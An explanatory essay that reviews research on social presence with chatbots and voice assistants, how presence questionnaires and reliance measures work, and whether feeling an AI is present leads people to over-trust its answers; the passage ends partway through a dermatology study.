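# Does feeling that a conversational AI is present make people over-trust what it says?

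## What does it mean to feel that a conversational AI is present?

Social presence is the feeling of being with another social being through a medium. Researchers introduced the term in the 1970s to describe people communicating over telecommunication links, and have since extended it to virtual characters, robots, voice assistants and chatbots, where the other party is a program. Researchers have separately studied how well people match their trust in a program to its accuracy. Both lines of research bear on whether people who feel that an AI is present become more willing to accept its answers, including the wrong ones.

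In an invented example, a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache late one evening and asks the voice assistant in her kitchen whether she can also take ibuprofen. The assistant uses her name and tells her in a pleasant voice that the two are fine together. This is wrong, because combining them raises the risk of serious bleeding.

A woman who asks a voice assistant whether to take a tablet may feel less alone, grow fond of the assistant, or believe its answer. These reactions often occur together, but each can occur without the others. She could feel accompanied and still call a pharmacist, or find the cheerful voice grating and take the tablet anyway because the assistant has been right about everything else that week. Only believing the answer puts her in danger, but a questionnaire about presence measures whether she feels accompanied.

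### Being there and being with

Spatial presence is the sense of being in a place that a medium shows, as when someone in a virtual-reality headset steps back from the edge of a computer-drawn cliff. Social presence is a "sense of being with another", according to *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018), which covered 152 studies of what raises or lowers the feeling. In the review's account, spatial presence depends on how vividly a person experiences the surroundings, while social presence requires another entity that appears sentient.

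Feeling *in* a place is different from feeling *with* someone. A person can have a strong sense of being in a virtual cathedral when nobody else is there, and can feel that they are with someone on a telephone call without being in the same room.

A plain text chat shows no place for "there" to refer to. But its replies depend on what the person has just typed, and this suggests that something at the other end has taken in the message. *Social Presence*, a set of lecture slides by Hartmann (2023), allows for this by treating body and mind as separate things that an observer may or may not perceive. An observer who perceives a mind but no body still has the impression that another intelligence is present.

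Co-presence is the narrower sense that oneself and the other are together and aware of each other. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, treat it as one of six components of social presence. Usage varies between papers. Oh and colleagues use "co-presence" to mean social presence, while the International Society for Presence Research's statement *The Concept of Presence* (2000) reserves the word for the illusion of sharing a physical location. Mutual awareness is the more useful meaning for chatbots, since few users imagine the chatbot is sitting beside them.

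Harms and Biocca also assigned 240 students to a five-minute get-to-know-you conversation, held face to face, by instant messaging or by video link. On a seven-point scale, co-presence averaged 5.11 face to face, 4.50 by text and 4.53 by video, with no real difference between text and video. The text group rated mutual understanding of messages and emotions higher than the video group did. These results ran against theory, and Harms and Biocca acknowledged that their questionnaire might not be sensitive enough to detect differences between media. The experiment supports the claim that typed words can convey a sense of being with somebody, but because every partner was human, it doesn't show whether a program typing similar words would do so equally well.

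People can feel that a conversational AI is present without being fooled about the device. The woman in the kitchen, for example, knows she is talking to a loudspeaker. The society's statement describes presence as a property of the person, not the technology. It says that presence varies from moment to moment, that a stray event can break it, and that except in extreme cases the person can correctly report using a machine.

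The same statement describes presence as a partial failure to notice the technology's role, a definition that is hard to apply to conversational AI. During a telephone call, the caller stops noticing the technology and is aware only of the other person, but with a chatbot the technology is the conversation partner. Whether the feeling of presence is a mistake therefore depends on what the user feels is there. A user who feels the presence of a human being is wrong, but one who feels the presence of something that takes in words and answers them is arguably right.

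### How the idea changed

In the 1960s, the sociologist Erving Goffman wrote about how people behave in public places. He used "co-presence" for people who are physically near enough, in a street or a room, to perceive one another and to notice that others perceive them. This makes them accessible to each other in a way that absent people are not.

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie brought the problem to business communication in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976). They defined social presence as the other person's "degree of salience", or roughly how much that person stands out as real during the exchange. Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich note in *Social Presence* (2021) that the 1976 book treats presence as "a quality of the medium itself". On that view, a video link would have more presence than a telephone line, whoever is using it, because it carries faces and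 gestures as well as voices. Short, Williams and Christie ranked media by having people rate them on scales such as cold to warm, so warmth was part of how they measured presence from the start.

The communication scholar Joseph Walther rejected this determinism in the 1990s. He argued, in Oh and colleagues' summary, that people adapt to the channel they have. Given enough time, they can become as close by text as face to face, and sometimes closer, because writers choose what to reveal. If so, a ranking of media is not enough to predict how present a partner will feel.

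Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003), in *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, reviewed the competing theories and set out criteria for a better one. Their line of work treated presence as an experience of another mind. One definition from Biocca's group, which Kreijns and colleagues reproduce, refers to awareness of "another sentient being" and explicitly includes artificial beings. Biocca and Harms (2003), in *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2*, offered the project's questionnaire for studies of people interacting with other humans or with artificially intelligent agents. In an abstract in the International Society for Presence Research's *Presence at ICA 2004* (2004), they described the feeling that a "human being or intelligence is accessible and co-present", which is close to Goffman's wording.

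Later definitions loosened Goffman's condition that people actually perceive each other, requiring only that one party *feels* the other is there. A program can meet that requirement whatever one thinks about machine minds.

### Anthropomorphism, warmth and attachment

Three neighbouring ideas often get mixed up with social presence. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. Warmth is the impression that a partner is friendly and means well, as distinct from the impression that it is competent. One-sided attachment is the bond that an audience member forms with a media figure who does not know that the audience member exists; researchers call it parasocial. Each can occur alone, as these invented cases show:

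| What occurs | An example without the other three |
|---|---|
| Social presence | A man disputes a bill with a curt automated agent. He feels that something is there, following his argument and answering it. He finds it cold, would deny that it has any human qualities, and forgets it by dinner. |
| Anthropomorphism | An office worker says that the printer hates her. She does not feel in company, and she would happily replace it. |
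| Warmth | A hotel guest finds a kind printed note from the manager on the pillow. The manager seems friendly, but the guest does not feel that anyone is in contact with him. |
| One-sided attachment | A viewer misses a rude television detective for months between series, when there is nobody on the screen to feel present. |

Some experimental evidence supports treating presence and warmth as separate. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of a 2019 chatbot experiment, found that a more conversational style raised a chatbot's social presence but had no significant total effect on its perceived warmth. In daily use the two probably rise together more often than not, so a study that measures only one of them cannot show which was responsible for its results.

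People now apply the word "parasocial" freely to chatbots, but Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced it in 1956 for the intimacy that audiences feel with broadcast performers, in an encounter that is "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer". Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that conversation with an AI fits no part of this description, because the program replies, each turn depends on the last, and the user steers as much as the program does. One objection is that the program cannot feel anything in return, so the user is only projecting. Banks answers that people project inner lives onto their dogs too, and nobody calls that relationship parasocial. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since few people doubt that a dog feels something. But the argument about how the conversation is structured does not depend on it, since a voice assistant can answer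 a question about ibuprofen and a television detective cannot. People do become attached to chatbots, sometimes deeply, and Banks does not deny it. The dispute is over whether a term made for broadcasting describes that attachment.

### Computers as social actors

Much of the expectation that people will respond socially to a chatbot rests on older work with desktop computers. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to machines they know to be machines, a claim usually called "computers are social actors". They reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so a machine that praises someone's work sets off the same automatic reaction as a person would. They distinguished this reaction from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious, effortful belief. *The User-In-Context Framework*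 (2026) notes that the effects appeared even in users who denied that computers warranted social treatment.

The best-known demonstration, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone more kindly when speaking to that person than when speaking to a third party. Nass and colleagues had students take a lesson from a computer, which then tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students rated the lesson on the same computer, and others on an identical machine in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5 on a ten-point index, with ten students in each group.

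Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and both groups averaged 5.7. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had earlier used robots to test the politeness effect from *Are People Polite to Computers* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999). Theirs was a conceptual replication, meaning a test of the same idea with different materials, and their data did not support the hypotheses either. The wider record is mixed, since other indirect tests have succeeded, including one of reciprocity towards the voice assistant Alexa.

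Heyselaar proposes that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. That fits the pattern, but a single null result cannot show that an effect has faded. The 1994 study had ten people per group, so it could have overstated an effect that was small from the beginning, and Heyselaar's sample was large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Heyselaar also suggests that people used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both.

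Desktop computers without a voice or a name are quite different from modern chatbots, but *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the claim should still hold for chatbots because they are newer and give richer social cues. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and on Heyselaar's account the claim should hold less well as chatbots become ordinary. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) asks instead which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again, which seems the better question.

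The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial agent or a human partner who performed equally well. People behaved less generously towards agents, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, and found them less likeable (0.35) and less socially present (0.28). The presence figure comes from only nine studies, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it changes depending on how missing results are handled. Trust did not differ significantly, whether measured as an attitude or as behaviour. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so few can have used anything like a current language model.

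People's responses also depend more on what they believe about their partner than they would if those responses were purely automatic. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI outperformed humans only when it was labelled as human. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reviews work that also suggests the response is not purely automatic, because users' politeness towards an AI wears off over an interaction, and faster than it does between people. The claim that everyone automatically treats a machine as a person looks wrong, but a weaker version still stands, in which people carry some social habits over to some machines some of the time.

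### A feeling in place of evidence

The weaker version is enough to raise a concern about the woman in the kitchen. The assistant's pleasant voice, prompt reply and use of her name helped make it feel present, but they have no bearing on whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. A designer could remove all three and show the same false answer as text on a screen.

Between people, such signs are useful evidence. A pharmacist who has visibly listened has probably understood the question, and will have to answer for a mistake. Someone used to relying on those signs might well do the same with a machine, without deciding to. Oh and colleagues cite studies that hint at this by linking social presence with persuasion and trust. In one, shoppers who felt more social presence on a retail website also trusted the site more. But trusting a shop is very different from accepting a false statement about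 a drug, and a correlation does not show which came first. The worry is that people may take a feeling that carries no information about accuracy as evidence that the answer is accurate.

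## How is that feeling measured, and what do the scores capture?

Researchers nearly always measure felt presence with a questionnaire that people fill in after the conversation, but they have never settled on one. Sterna and Zibrek (2021), in *Psychology in Virtual Reality*, counted roughly 40 questionnaires in a single review of the field. Researchers had put most of them together for individual studies and had properly tested only a few. Two experiments that both report "social presence" may therefore have used quite different questions, and what a high score means depends on how the questions are worded.

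### Warm media and warm websites

Short, Williams and Christie had people rate a medium on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives. Later researchers adopted the pairs unsociable–sociable, insensitive–sensitive, cold–warm and impersonal–personal. A person's score is the average of their ratings across the pairs.

None of these pairs measures whether people feel that somebody is there. Short and colleagues could take somebody's presence for granted because they were comparing ways for people to communicate with each other. With a chatbot, whether users feel that somebody is there is the main thing a researcher wants to find out.

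In the early 2000s David Gefen and Detmar Straub, who studied trust in online shops, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with five statements. Each described a website as giving a sense of one quality, which was human contact, personalness, sociability, human warmth or human sensitivity. The questionnaire is short and easy to adapt, and researchers have reused it widely, often just replacing "website" with "chatbot". But four of the five statements use the old adjectives turned into nouns, and only "human contact" comes close to the idea of being with someone.

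A user who finds a chatbot friendly will therefore score high on this scale almost automatically. If the same user also reports liking the chatbot, the two answers agree partly because the researcher asked the same thing twice.

Some researchers include warmth in their definition of social presence as well as in their questionnaire items. *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots* describes chatbots with high social presence as "warm, anthropomorphic, and empathetic", and *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Government Chatbot Empathy* counts intimacy as one of four dimensions of presence. Even scales of co-presence can include warmth. *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars* (Nowak, 2000) measured co-presence partly by whether the partner communicated coldness rather than warmth and created a sense of distance or closeness.

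A score that blends presence with friendliness is close to useless to a researcher who wants to know which of the two leads people to accept an answer. There is a case for blending them, though, because Short and colleagues' original definition of presence covered the relationship between two people as well as the salience of the other person, and being in someone's company usually involves some feeling towards them. Sterna and Zibrek seem about right that a character's presence may make people feel warmly towards it in some situations but not in all of them.

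### The Networked Minds inventory

Harms and Biocca's questionnaire, the Networked Minds inventory, is about the other party rather than the medium. They began with 88 statements. Five presence researchers reviewed these and kept 69, and a pilot study with 76 people helped them cut the list to 50. Harms and Biocca then wrote a mirrored version of each statement, pairing "I noticed (my partner)" with "(My partner) noticed me". They tested all 100 on the 240 students who had talked face to face, by text or by video, and kept 36, six for each of six subscales.

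Respondents rate each statement from one to seven. For a statement that indicates low presence, such as "Understanding (my partner) was difficult", the researcher subtracts the answer from eight. A subscale's score is the average of its six answers.

| Subscale | One of its six statements | Average face to face | Average by text or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | "(My partner) noticed me." | 5.11 | 4.51 |
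| Attentional allocation | "(My partner) remained focused on me throughout our interaction." | 4.93 | 4.44 |
| Message understanding | "My thoughts were clear to (my partner)." | 5.08 | 4.62 |
| Affective understanding | "(My partner) could tell how I felt." | 4.25 | 3.46 |
| Emotional interdependence | "I was sometimes influenced by (my partner's) moods." | 3.79 | 3.54 |
| Behavioural interdependence | "I reciprocated (my partner's) actions." | 4.41 | 4.27 |

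The first four subscales distinguished face-to-face conversation from the other two kinds. The two interdependence subscales did not, although their averages differed in the same direction.

The subscale names in the table follow Harms and Biocca's list of final items. Their tables of results attach three of the names to different rows, but the overall averages they report for each subscale only add up with the names arranged as here. They report the puzzling finding that text beat video on the understanding of messages and emotions. Judging by the averages, text instead beat video on the understanding of messages (4.82 against 4.42) and behavioural interdependence (4.46 against 4.08). Video did not beat text on any of the six subscales. The advantage of text is less strange on this reading, since people typing to each other do little except respond to what the other has just typed.

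Harms and Biocca also measured how consistently people answered within each subscale, using Cronbach's alpha, which approaches one when the answers to a set of items rise and fall together. The alphas ran from .81 to .87, which is good, but they are probably slightly too high because the same 240 students were used to choose the items. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure presence, since five synonyms for "friendly" would have one too.

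Later researchers have not always found the same six subscales. *Supplemental Data on the Networked Minds Survey* analyses a customised version that people completed after working with a human partner, either face to face or in virtual reality. The answers again fell into six groups, but different ones, including clarity of communication, satisfaction with results and managing the conversation. Several statements in this version were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed working with my partner", and the researchers dropped both statements about moods because they fitted poorly with the rest. Ratings for the group they named social awareness were more than one standard deviation higher face to face than in virtual reality without visible bodies. However, that group also included the statement that the system was well suited to the task, which has nothing to do with feeling that someone is present.

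Agreement between two presence questionnaires is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. In *Measuring Quality of Mediated Social Communication* (2022), groups made a decision together over either Microsoft Teams or Mibo, a meeting tool in which people move around and hear each other from different directions. The researchers expected Mibo to create more presence. Participants who scored higher on Networked Minds also tended to score higher on a newer questionnaire, but neither questionnaire showed a significant difference between the tools. The tools may have felt alike, or both questionnaires may have missed the same difference, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

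### One man, two scores

The earlier invented case of a man disputing a bill with a curt automated agent shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose he chats with the agent by text for ten minutes. It follows his argument, corrects a date he got wrong and refuses the refund. He then rates Gefen and Straub's five statements and the six co-presence statements from Networked Minds, all from one to seven.

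| Gefen and Straub's statements, in brief | His answer | Networked Minds co-presence, in brief | His answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of human contact | 2 | I noticed it | 6 |
| Sense of personalness | 1 | It noticed me | 6 |
| Sense of sociability | 1 | Its presence was obvious to me | 6 |
| Sense of human warmth | 1 | My presence was obvious to it | 5 |
| Sense of human sensitivity | 2 | It caught my attention | 6 |
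| | | I caught its attention | 5 |
| **Average** | **1.4** | **Average** | **5.7** |

He scored near the bottom of the first scale for social presence, but on the second he scored higher for co-presence than Harms and Biocca's students did, on average, with a person in the same room. His answers are consistent because the two scales' statements are about different things.

Suppose that the agent also misstated what he owes, and he believed it. A researcher using the first scale would record that he accepted a wrong answer without feeling any presence, while one using the second would record that he accepted it and did feel presence. If a study included many people like him, its conclusion would depend on which scale it used. The scales can also disagree in the other direction. A customer who is charmed by a chatbot's cheerful greeting but never feels that it takes in what she types would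 score high on the first scale and low on the second.

### When the partner is a program

Half of the statements in the Networked Minds inventory are about what the partner noticed, attended to or understood. When the partner is a person, someone rating these statements is guessing about another mind. Biocca and Harms intended the inventory for artificial agents as well as humans, but a statement such as "(My partner) noticed me" is ambiguous when the partner is a chatbot.

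One respondent may agree because the program registered the message, as any working chatbot does. Another may agree because it felt *as if* something had noticed. A third may have had that same feeling but answer "strongly disagree" because they believe software doesn't notice anything. The score then mixes an experience with an opinion about machines, and the researcher cannot separate them afterwards.

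Statements about understanding are also hard to interpret. Someone who agrees that "(My partner) found it easy to understand me" may only mean that the chatbot's replies were to the point. A chatbot that gives better answers will score higher on that statement, so if people who give high scores also trust the chatbot more, some of that trust may be reasonable.

People do answer such statements about a program. von der Pütten, Krämer and Gratch, in *Who's there?*, sat 83 adults from the Los Angeles area in front of an animated woman on a screen. She asked about their most special experience of the previous day, what they were proudest of in themselves, and the biggest disappointment of their lives. The experimenters told half the participants that she was a computer program and the other half that she was copying another participant's movements. In fact she was always a program. For some participants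 she nodded while they spoke, and for the rest she blinked, breathed and shifted her posture but did not react to them.

What participants believed about the character did not affect any presence score. Across all conditions, attention averaged 4.78 out of seven and mutual understanding 4.39, so participants were quite willing to credit the character with listening. Nodding raised mutual awareness, one part of co-presence, but not the other four Networked Minds scores or the score on a separate five-item scale by Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues. The one positive result is not strong evidence, because it is based on two statements and has a p-value of .035 with six outcomes tested.

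The result for attention is more troubling, because participants gave similar attention ratings to a character that responded to them and to one that only stared. One reason may be that half of the attention statements in the full inventory concern the respondent's own attention, and people tend to concentrate during an experiment whatever is on the screen. Averaging these with the statements about the partner's attention can hide differences in how attentive the partner seemed. A researcher who wants to know whether people felt that an AI was attending to them would do better to report the statements about the partner separately.

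The *Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory* (Biocca and Harms, 2003) includes measures of symmetry (roughly, whether the awareness is mutual), which have no obvious equivalent for AI. With two people, a researcher can give both the questionnaire and compare their answers. A language model would also fill it in if prompted, but nobody has shown that its answers would reflect any awareness of the user.

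Researchers mostly handle these problems by editing the scales. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) used the inventory for an AI that people could hear but not see, and left out behavioural interdependence because participants only talked to the agent and had no joint task. It measured liking on a separate scale, which avoids the problem with the website statements. *L2 growth mindset in AI-mediated language learning* took a presence scale from distance education and changed its target from "educational technology" to "AI chatbot". Such edits are reasonable, but they can change what an honest answer means, so evidence that the original scale worked doesn't automatically apply to the edited version.

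### Presence and humanlikeness

A higher presence score doesn't necessarily mean that a system seems more human. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca published in 2003. They varied whether a partner in a virtual environment had a highly humanlike image, a less humanlike one or no image. People felt more co-presence with the *less* humanlike image than with the highly humanlike one. According to the summary in *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), this is because a realistic face raises expectations that the partner's behaviour then fails to meet. Nowak and Biocca also varied whether people thought the partner was a human or a computer, and this had no effect on their presence scores.

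Nowak's dissertation, from three years earlier, describes an experiment of the same design that produced the opposite ranking. All 134 students heard the same recorded woman introduce herself as a possible teammate for an online scavenger hunt. The less humanlike image was an abstract face with little more than eyes and a mouth. The partner seemed more co-present with a humanlike face, or with no face at all, than with the abstract one.

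The discrepancy might come from the direction of scoring. On the dissertation's co-presence statements, one meant "strongly agree" and five meant "strongly disagree", so answers agreeing that the partner was involved have to be reversed before a high total can mean high presence. A mistake at that step would reverse the ranking. This is only a guess, and it doesn't show which report is right.

Neither ranking supports treating presence as humanlikeness. In the 2003 article, a more human face went with a lower score, and in the dissertation, a voice alone scored about as high as a human face. In a 2005 study, Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues varied both the appearance and behaviour of virtual characters and found that co-presence was lowest when the two were badly mismatched. A lifelike avatar may therefore score low because its behaviour doesn't match its appearance, and a plain text chatbot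 can score high without seeming human.

Humanlikeness scales contain quite different items from co-presence scales. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people rate Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, on pairs such as machinelike–humanlike, artificial–lifelike and dead–alive. The man with the bill could choose "machinelike" without changing any of his co-presence answers. But the two kinds of scale overlap somewhat, since the same list includes apathetic–responsive, which would fit well in a presence questionnaire.

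Some recent studies combine social presence with perceived humanlikeness. *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots* treats social presence as one component of perceived humanlikeness, together with anthropomorphism and authenticity. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* uses a single scale for humanlike characteristics and social presence, and a separate one for warmth. A combined score may predict attachment or use quite well, but it cannot show when presence and humanlikeness diverge, as they did in Nowak and Biocca's study.

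### Can a questionnaire establish presence at all?

Mel Slater, who studies virtual reality, argued in 2004 that questionnaires alone cannot show that people experience a feeling of presence. He invented a quality, the "colourfulness" of the previous day, and asked people to rate it. They answered readily, and their ratings were related to their other answers about the day in ways that looked meaningful, even though nobody had thought of colourfulness as a mental state before he asked about it. Likewise, a customer who has just asked a chatbot for a refund may not have felt that anyone was present until a questionnaire item suggested it.

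A fair reason to measure social presence by asking people about it is that it is a feeling, and a person's own account is the closest we can get to a feeling. Doctors rely on patients' ratings of pain for the same reason. But patients know what pain is before a doctor asks about it, and it is less clear that people already know what social presence is when they are asked to rate it.

Experiments provide a better defence. If researchers secretly vary the partner, and scores change as predicted among people who saw only one version, the questionnaire is probably measuring something that happened during the conversation. Harms and Biocca's scores distinguished face-to-face conversation from the other conditions, as predicted, but weren't higher for video than for text, as they should have been. Even when scores change as predicted, the change might reflect enjoyment or ease rather than a feeling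 of presence.

The remaining option is to watch what people do. In virtual reality, the usual measure is distance. People who feel that someone is there should keep about as far from a virtual character as they would from a person, and several studies that Sterna and Zibrek review found familiar patterns of distance. Researchers have also tracked eye movements and recorded physiological signals. With these measures, participants don't have to interpret odd statements, and they may not realise what the researcher is measuring.

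The behaviour is hard to interpret. The distance people keep from a virtual character also depends on the character's facial expression and the gender of both parties. People may step around a character as they would a chair, so Sterna and Zibrek recommend comparisons with real obstacles. A racing heart could equally come from presence or from losing an argument about a bill. Sterna and Zibrek warn against assuming that any one signal corresponds to presence, and note that researchers have rarely tested behavioural measures for reliability.

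The choice of measure can also change the results. Bailenson and colleagues used self-reports, behaviour and a cognitive test in the same research, and the pattern of results depended on which one they used to measure co-presence. Sterna and Zibrek see room for both approaches and suggest checking each against the other, for example by testing whether a physiological signal changes at a "break in presence", when a person suddenly becomes aware of their real surroundings again. A chatbot might cause such a break by giving the same apology three times, word for word.

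Many of these measures don't suit conversational AI. Researchers can't measure how close people stand to a chatbot that exists only as text, for example. A voice that seems to come from a particular place gives them a little more to measure. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* logged how far people turned their heads over the session and how directly they faced the agent's position. People might face the voice because they feel someone is there, or only because turning towards a sound makes it easier to hear.

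Turn-taking is the most promising behaviour to measure for spoken AI, because it is part of every conversation. Arora and colleagues cite research that found an average gap of about 239 milliseconds between turns in spoken English. A researcher could record whether users leave similar gaps with an assistant, whether they say "mm-hm" while it talks, and whether they interrupt it as they would a recording. There is no accepted way to turn such records into a presence score.

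Arora and colleagues' own experiment shows that timing and the feeling of presence are connected. They had 18 people chat in a virtual café with a character run by a language model, which took about two seconds to respond. The character seemed more socially present when it filled the wait by tapping its fingers or folding its arms than when a loading symbol appeared above its head, even though the symbol more accurately showed what the system was doing. The sample was small and young, and the presence scores were again self-reports.

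Some researchers have treated social influence as a sign of presence, reasoning that people obey or conform only when somebody seems to be there. Von der Pütten and colleagues point out that in one prominent theory "social presence" in effect means social influence. Using social influence to measure presence is useless for studying over-trust, because if following a machine's instructions counts as evidence of presence, the two are linked by definition. Any test of whether presence makes people accept wrong answers needs a measure of presence that doesn't already include accepting them.

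### A questionnaire for artificial agents

The most thorough recent attempt at a common questionnaire is *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* by Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), which covers chatbots, virtual characters and social robots. They started from a survey of one conference series, in which 81 studies had used 89 questionnaires, and three-quarters of those questionnaires each appeared in only one paper. Over several years, with help from more than 100 researchers, they reduced 189 things that people had tried to measure to 19. *Development and validation of a robot social presence measurement dimension scale* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) presents a presence scale for robots alone.

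The long version has 90 statements and the short one has 24, and people rate each from −3 to 3. Social presence has its own items, separate from those for the agent's likeability, sociability, attentiveness and humanlike behaviour, and for the user's trust. The man with the bill could therefore rate the agent high on presence and attentiveness but low on likeability, and a researcher could see which of these ratings were associated with believing a false answer.

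The presence items are among the weaker parts of the questionnaire. Their alpha was .67 across 1,066 people, compared with an average of .72 for the whole questionnaire, and it was as low as .62 in one of the two samples. Fitrianie and colleagues also gave experts definitions of the concepts and had them judge which items belonged to each. When a social presence item was listed as a possible measure of another concept, the experts wrongly accepted it about a quarter of the time. This error rate was within the limit the team had set, but it was the highest in the questionnaire.

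The validation also relied on videos. In the first study, 192 people watched a 30-second clip of someone with ASIMO, a walking robot, and later studies used clips of many different agents. This let the team cover far more agents than it could have brought into a laboratory. But a viewer can only guess whether the person in the clip feels accompanied, while a user who has spent an hour talking to a chatbot can report their own feeling.

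Using separate scales side by side is safer until somebody tests these items on people in live conversation with current chatbots. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a Korean study of a counselling chatbot with 193 participants, used five items to measure social presence, with an alpha of .83, and four each for intimacy and trust in the chatbot's ability. People who fill in several scales at one sitting may still answer them alike, but the researcher can at least check whether those who felt closer to the chatbot also felt more strongly that it was there.

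## What is over-trust, and how can an experiment detect it?

Over-trust is trust that goes beyond what a system's reliability justifies, so asking people how much they trust an AI is not enough to detect it. A researcher has to compare their trust, or the decisions they make, with how often the AI is right. An experiment on whether feeling an AI's presence causes over-trust needs this comparison as well as a measure of presence, because even a good presence score only shows how accompanied people felt.

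### Trust and reliance

Researchers worried about over-trust in autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two opposite mistakes. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

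Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or taking the tablet. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator who trusts a system may still leave it off because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is not worth the effort. The woman who asks her kitchen assistant about ibuprofen might believe its answer but take nothing because her headache has gone, or doubt the answer but take the tablet anyway because the pharmacy is shut.

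Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Over-trust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See also ask how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an assistant is nearly always right about train times and often wrong about drug interactions. Someone who trusts it equally on both may trust it about the right amount on average, but far too much about drugs.

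### What a trust rating leaves out

A trust rating alone doesn't show whether people over-trust a chatbot. An average rating of six out of seven may be about right for a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly and much too high for one that answers 60% correctly. Researchers also can't convert the rating into a percentage and compare it with the chatbot's accuracy, because nobody has defined how accurate a chatbot must be to deserve a six.

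A better question is how many of the chatbot's next 100 answers the user expects to be right. If she expects 90 and it gets 70 right, she has overestimated it by 20 answers. But she may not act on that expectation.

A rise in trust is just as ambiguous. If people trust a sociable chatbot more than a plain one, their trust may have moved closer to the level its reliability justifies or further above it. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people often trust chatbots because of fluent language, social presence and quick replies, rather than because the chatbots have proved reliable. These are poor reasons for trust, but someone who trusts an accurate chatbot because of them may still trust it about the right amount.

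Generally trusting people can still be careful. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

### First answer, advice, final answer

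To measure reliance, researchers usually have people answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

When the answers are numbers, a researcher can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

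Suppose someone guesses that a firm has 40 employees, a chatbot tells her it has 80, and she settles on 60. Her weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved halfway towards the chatbot's number. A score of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

The formula doesn't include the true answer. If the firm really has 80 employees, she should have moved further, and if it has 40, she shouldn't have moved at all, but her score is 0.5 either way. Scores also become erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who says 40, hears 41 and changes to 43 gets a score of 3. If the advice is exactly 40, the formula divides by zero.

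When questions have right and wrong answers, some researchers report how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, or how often people switch to its answer after disagreeing. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 study of people's illusions about their own competence, gives formulas for both. Agreement can be high simply because people would have given the same answers without the AI. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

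*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses two measures that do:

share of wrong first answers corrected by good advice = (wrong first answers that became right after right advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by right advice)

share of right first answers kept against bad advice = (right first answers that stayed right after wrong advice) / (all right first answers followed by wrong advice)

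Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 1 on both. Someone who accepted all of its advice would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignored all of it would score the reverse, so either measure alone is misleading.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used both measures with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". After each rating, an AI rating appeared on a similar slider, and the dermatologist could revise the first answer. The AI didn't converse. The researchers said it was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the 24 images.

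The dermatologists rarely over-relied on the AI because they rarely relied on its advice, whether good or bad. They corrected only 139 of their 1,384 wrong first answers (10%) after good advice, and kept 487 of their 569 right first answers (86%) despite bad advice.

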